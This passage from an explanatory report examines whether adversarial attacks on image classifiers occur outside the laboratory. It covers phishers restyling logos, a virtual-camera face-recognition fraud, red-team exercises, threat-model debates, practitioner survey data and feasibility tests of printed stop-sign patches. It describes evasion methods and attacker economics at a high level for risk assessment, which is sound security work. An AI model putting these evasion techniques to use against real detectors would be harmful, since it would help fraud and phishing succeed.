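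Because the cars memorise signs, a defence against a hiding attack only has to reveal the sign once before the car reaches it, while a defence against a false sign has to reject the poster at every moment when the car could memorise it.

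## Evasion outside the laboratory: incidents, practitioners and risk assessments

Researchers carried out all the attacks on photographs, tissue slides and road signs. Criminals also need to get images past classifiers. In one documented case they did so by restyling logos, and in another by feeding a generated video into a face check. Neither case involved a sparse perturbation. Criminals may have easier methods, or they may use sparse perturbations without anyone noticing.

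### Phishing pages that confused a working detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether phishers, who imitate companies' login pages to steal passwords, use the methods that researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company's phishing detector that was already in everyday use.

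PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* reproduces a record of the case from ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems run by the US research organisation MITRE. The detector combines several image classifiers into one phishing score, which determines whether it blocks the page. For example, one classifier measures how closely a page resembles a known brand, and another detects input forms.

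In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages, and the ATLAS record includes a count of the methods the phishers used.

| Method | Count |
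|---|---|
| Restyled the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used another logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Used several forms or images | 10 |
| Added a patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised the login form | 6 |
| Masked part of the image | 3 |

The counts total 147, so if they cover the 100 pages, some pages combined methods. Anyone with an image editor could make these changes, and Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence that a phisher had used gradients for any of them. The changes fooled the classifier that compares pages with known brands, but other parts of the detector still identified the pages as phishing.

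The sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so reviewers would not have seen any page it accepted with high confidence. Many sparse attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where this kind of review might find it. If an attacker had kept editing until the detector misclassified the page with high confidence, the page would not have been in the sample.

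Phishers no longer have to make every change by hand. *Visual obfuscation*, a page by the security vendor Push Security, describes phishing kits that vary a page's layout, background, logos and colours almost without limit. These are the same kinds of change as in the table, and phishers can make them without knowing which pixels matter to the classifier.

### Getting past the whole system

A phisher or spammer has to get past a whole system, and the classifier is only one part of it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers and uses deep learning mainly in the last. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The system's response is also delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer may not learn which change made a difference. A search like Sparse-RS needs a score after every trial edit, so it would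 have little information to guide it.

The researchers also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last among the top teams. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries therefore leaves out the attacker's working time, which may cost more than the queries. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that the researchers found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none included human effort.

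### Face recognition: a fraud and three exercises

The other criminal case involved a tax system that verified users by their faces. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* describes how the attackers made a video of the victim's face and presented it through a virtual camera, an app that replaces the phone's camera feed with other images. They then used the victim's account to send fraudulent invoices. MITRE puts the losses at more than $77 million in what appears to be the same case.

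With a virtual camera, the attacker chooses every pixel that the app receives. This solves part of the delivery problem that defeats isolated pixel edits on road signs. These attackers could have tried a few-pixel edit, but it would have had to make the classifier output a particular person's identity, and such targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. Making a convincing video of the victim requires no knowledge of the classifier's weaknesses.

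ATLAS also includes exercises by red teams, who attack a system to test it. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes how MITRE's own team altered what a camera recorded in order to make a commercial service return a chosen wrong identity. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that a team from the biometrics company iProov used widely available face-swap software and a virtual camera to pass an identity check in a test environment.

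The exercise closest to the research literature is PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*. The red team obtained the target model and its data, computed adversarial inputs offline, and submitted them to the production system through an exposed interface. JSMA needs the same combination of white-box access and digital delivery. But the team's published steps do not specify images or a limit on the number of changed values, so the exercise is not evidence that anyone has used a sparse perturbation against a service.

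NIST's 2025 taxonomy distinguishes control over a model's input from access to the model, which helps separate the crimes from the exercise. The phishers and tax fraudsters had a great deal of control over the input and used it to make large changes that required little or no knowledge of the model. The Azure team had to obtain the model before it could compute anything.

### Do limits on changed pixels match real constraints?

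Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that research on defences has mostly studied a game that real attackers have no reason to play. In that game, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly, as measured by a metric such as the L0 count. They list five kinds of constraint that an attacker might face instead.

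| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that nobody can detect | They found no convincing example |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
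| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain message or function | An advertisement in a spam email |
| No constraint | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A limit on changed pixels fits none of these constraints well. A sparse edit doesn't meet the first, because a bright dot is often visible. It does preserve the picture's content, but so do cropping, adding a border and filming the screen, all of which change nearly every pixel. Pirates already use such changes, and people who watch a pirated boxing match put up with them. Someone posting a banned photograph can make similar changes, as long as people can still see what it shows.

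Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down. Either attack works from every angle and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A driver who wants to avoid traffic-camera fines could cover the number plate with simulated mud, which would prevent both the software and a human reviewer from reading it.

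They make an exception for earlier spam-filter research, which limited the number of changed features but gave a realistic reason for the limit. A medical provider who alters scans to deceive an insurer also has more reason than most attackers to keep the image nearly intact.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a well-known MNIST classifier that its designers had trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, with no access to the model's weights or training data. The attack worked because the designers had not prepared the classifier for this kind of change. Half of the successful searches needed at most six queries. A line one pixel wide changes at most 28 of the 784 pixels, so the attack may have been fairly sparse.

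An attacker may not need to alter anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images and waits for a mistake. If a filter misses a fraction *e* of banned pictures, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* pictures gets through is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a classifier misses 5% of offensive pictures and the misses are independent, someone who submits 20 different pictures has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. This method suits someone who wants to post any offensive picture, but not someone who needs to post a particular one.

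### The case for testing the worst case

One reply is that a defence has to work against attacks nobody has used yet. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues this after breaking seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working, so if detectors learn to recognise blurred and cropped logos, phishers may have more reason to compute their edits. A sparse attack can also expose a weakness that ordinary testing misses, as the one-pixel attack on the breast-cancer detector did.

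Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees with their paper's argument that a defence should count as less secure if it makes more mistakes on ordinary images. He argues that the number of errors is only one consideration, and that an error matters more if an attacker can find it easily, repeat it reliably or use it against several models. He also thinks developers should estimate how often an attacker will be present, because assuming either constant attack or none at all is usually unrealistic.

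The median filter that Xu and colleagues tested shows how this estimate could guide a decision. If a fraction *p* of uploads are adversarial and all mistakes cost the same, the filter is worthwhile when:

p × accuracy gained on attacked images > (1 − p) × accuracy lost on ordinary images

On CIFAR-10, the 2 × 2 filter raised accuracy on images altered by the Carlini–Wagner sparse attack from zero to at least 85%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.55 percentage points. It raises overall accuracy only if more than about 6% of uploads are attacks of this kind, and few services are likely to face that many. But if missing a weapon or banned picture does far more harm than an ordinary error, the filter could be worthwhile at a much lower attack rate.

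The lack of reported attacks is also limited evidence that attacks are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that attackers may already compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for research on identifying adversarial examples after the fact. A picture that a moderation system wrongly accepts looks like any other accepted picture, and an attacker who uses a substitute model may submit only one picture. Many organisations may not be looking for attacks. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their machine-learning models.

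More recent papers still repeat the negative finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting network intrusions, states that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and does not report its own search for cases. The phishing study remains better evidence because it shows attackers getting past an image classifier by simpler means.

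### What practitioners let outsiders reach

The number of systems open to these attacks depends partly on what their owners make available. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They asked whether a third party (anyone outside the company and its clients) could obtain the model, submit inputs or see the outputs.

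Only 4.1% of participants, or about 11 people, reported that outsiders could both access the model and submit inputs, as white-box evasion requires. When model access was not required, the figure rose to 34.6%. The most common arrangement was to let outsiders submit inputs and see the results (32.8%), followed by no access (25.1%). Another 7.4% accepted inputs but revealed no outputs, so an attacker would have to rely on adversarial examples that transfer from another model.

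Participants also estimated how many queries an outsider could make. The table compares their answers with the query counts from published attacks. The answers came in broad bands, so each result is a range.

| Attack | Queries per image | Participants whose systems would allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| DPAttack on commercial services (dense) | About 20 | 29% to 44% |
| GreedyPixel on Google and Amazon | 400 | 24% to 29% |
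| Sparse-RS | Up to 10,000 | 17% to 24% |
| Original one-pixel search, per target label | Up to 40,400 | 17% to 24% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research assumes unrealistic numbers of queries, because most of the attacks they reviewed needed between 100 and 1,000 and only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. But the roughly 16% of participants who set no limit also allow that many queries, so more than 4.8% of participants' systems are open to these attacks.

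The survey covers AI systems of every kind, so the percentages may differ for image classifiers. About a fifth of participants skipped the question about queries, and the table counts them as not allowing any. The figures also leave out employees and clients, who often have more access than outsiders. A paying customer of an image-labelling service may count as a client.

Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) said they take models from third parties and train them further. An attacker who identifies the original model might be able to use it as a substitute for the deployed one. Carlini (2021), in *Attacks That Matter*, says that attackers of real image systems typically cannot make unlimited queries and do not know the network's architecture or how the system processes images. The processing matters particularly for sparse edits because resizing can erase them.

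### Testing whether an attack is feasible

A risk assessment multiplies the likelihood of an event by the harm it would cause. For a published attack, the likelihood depends partly on whether anyone can make it work. Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, propose two criteria, reproducibility and applicability. An attack is reproducible if a competent person can recreate it from the paper and its code, and applicable if it still works under conditions that the attacker does not control.

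Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applied both criteria to GRAPHITE, an attack on traffic-sign classifiers. GRAPHITE starts with changes that can cover the whole image and optimises them much as the Carlini–Wagner sparse attack does. If the result still fools the classifier on at least 80 of 100 transformed versions of the image, GRAPHITE removes the regions with the smallest gradients and optimises again. It repeats this until the attack fails, then uses the last patch that worked. The method reduces the altered area, as a sparse attack does, but produces printable patches.

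Researchers who reproduced GRAPHITE had to find several settings in the code because the paper left them out, and they had to fix faults in the code. Their version succeeded on 75.37% of transformed images, close to the published 77.53%. The rate fell to 54.97% on a different set of transformations, so the published figure depended partly on testing the patch under the conditions its designers had prepared for.

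Apruzzese and colleagues found that only half of the papers they reviewed had released their code, and Morshed and colleagues found that full repositories were even rarer among one-pixel studies.

To test applicability, Hamon and Junklewitz simulated errors in placing the patch and changes in what the camera records. The table shows the average success rate.

| Simulated change | Success rate |
|---|---|
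| None of those below | 70% |
| Darker image | 54% |
| Brighter image | 35% |
| Different perspective | 23% |
| Patch rotated and its hue changed, with changes in brightness, saturation and perspective | 7% to 18% |

They also printed patches on ordinary A4 paper and stuck them to a real European stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in lighting had fairly little effect, but a small change in the camera's angle could determine whether the attack worked. Even with expertise in both AI and cybersecurity, they could not find a reliable way to produce robust patches in the time they had. They conclude that an attack on a real road would take significant investment, and that random changes to a sign might have a similar effect with less investment.

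The researchers did not rule out that an intruder with remote access to cars, or to the servers that distribute their software, could alter images digitally across a whole fleet. This would avoid the printing and viewing-angle problems and greatly increase the harm, but it would first require a conventional break-in.

Of the two criteria, reproducibility is a minor obstacle for Sparse-RS, because other groups have already run it to compare it with their own attacks. Its applicability depends on where the attacker uses it. It could plausibly work against a service that returns scores, accepts files at the model's input size and doesn't monitor queries, but not on a road sign.

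### Whether AI tools lower the skill needed

AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs, could reduce the work of reproducing an attack. Hamon and Junklewitz spent much of their time rewriting code, fixing faults and finding missing settings, which are all programming tasks. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a similar comment about cybercrime, which says that optimising an adversarial example takes little work, while building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature takes a lot. If agents reduce that engineering work, more people could attempt attacks that now require a specialist.

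The available evidence is indirect. Microsoft's *AI vs AI detecting an AI obfuscated phishing campaign* (2025) describes criminals who used AI to disguise a phishing attack. They sent an SVG file, a type of image file that can contain program code, and it redirected anyone who opened it to a web page with a fake security check. Microsoft detected and blocked the campaign. The case shows that phishers use AI tools, but it is little evidence about adversarial images, because the criminals disguised code rather than altering pixels to fool an image classifier. In iProov's test, the red team similarly relied on face-swap software that was already widely available.

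Agents would help less with applicability. An agent can write a search that accounts for resizing and compression, but the attacker still has to find out what the service does to an upload and have enough queries to test the edits. On a road, someone still has to print the patch and place it accurately, and the camera has to see it from a suitable angle. Agents also reduce the work needed for simpler methods, since a program that generates hundreds of restyled logos is easier to write than one that finds a few decisive pixels.
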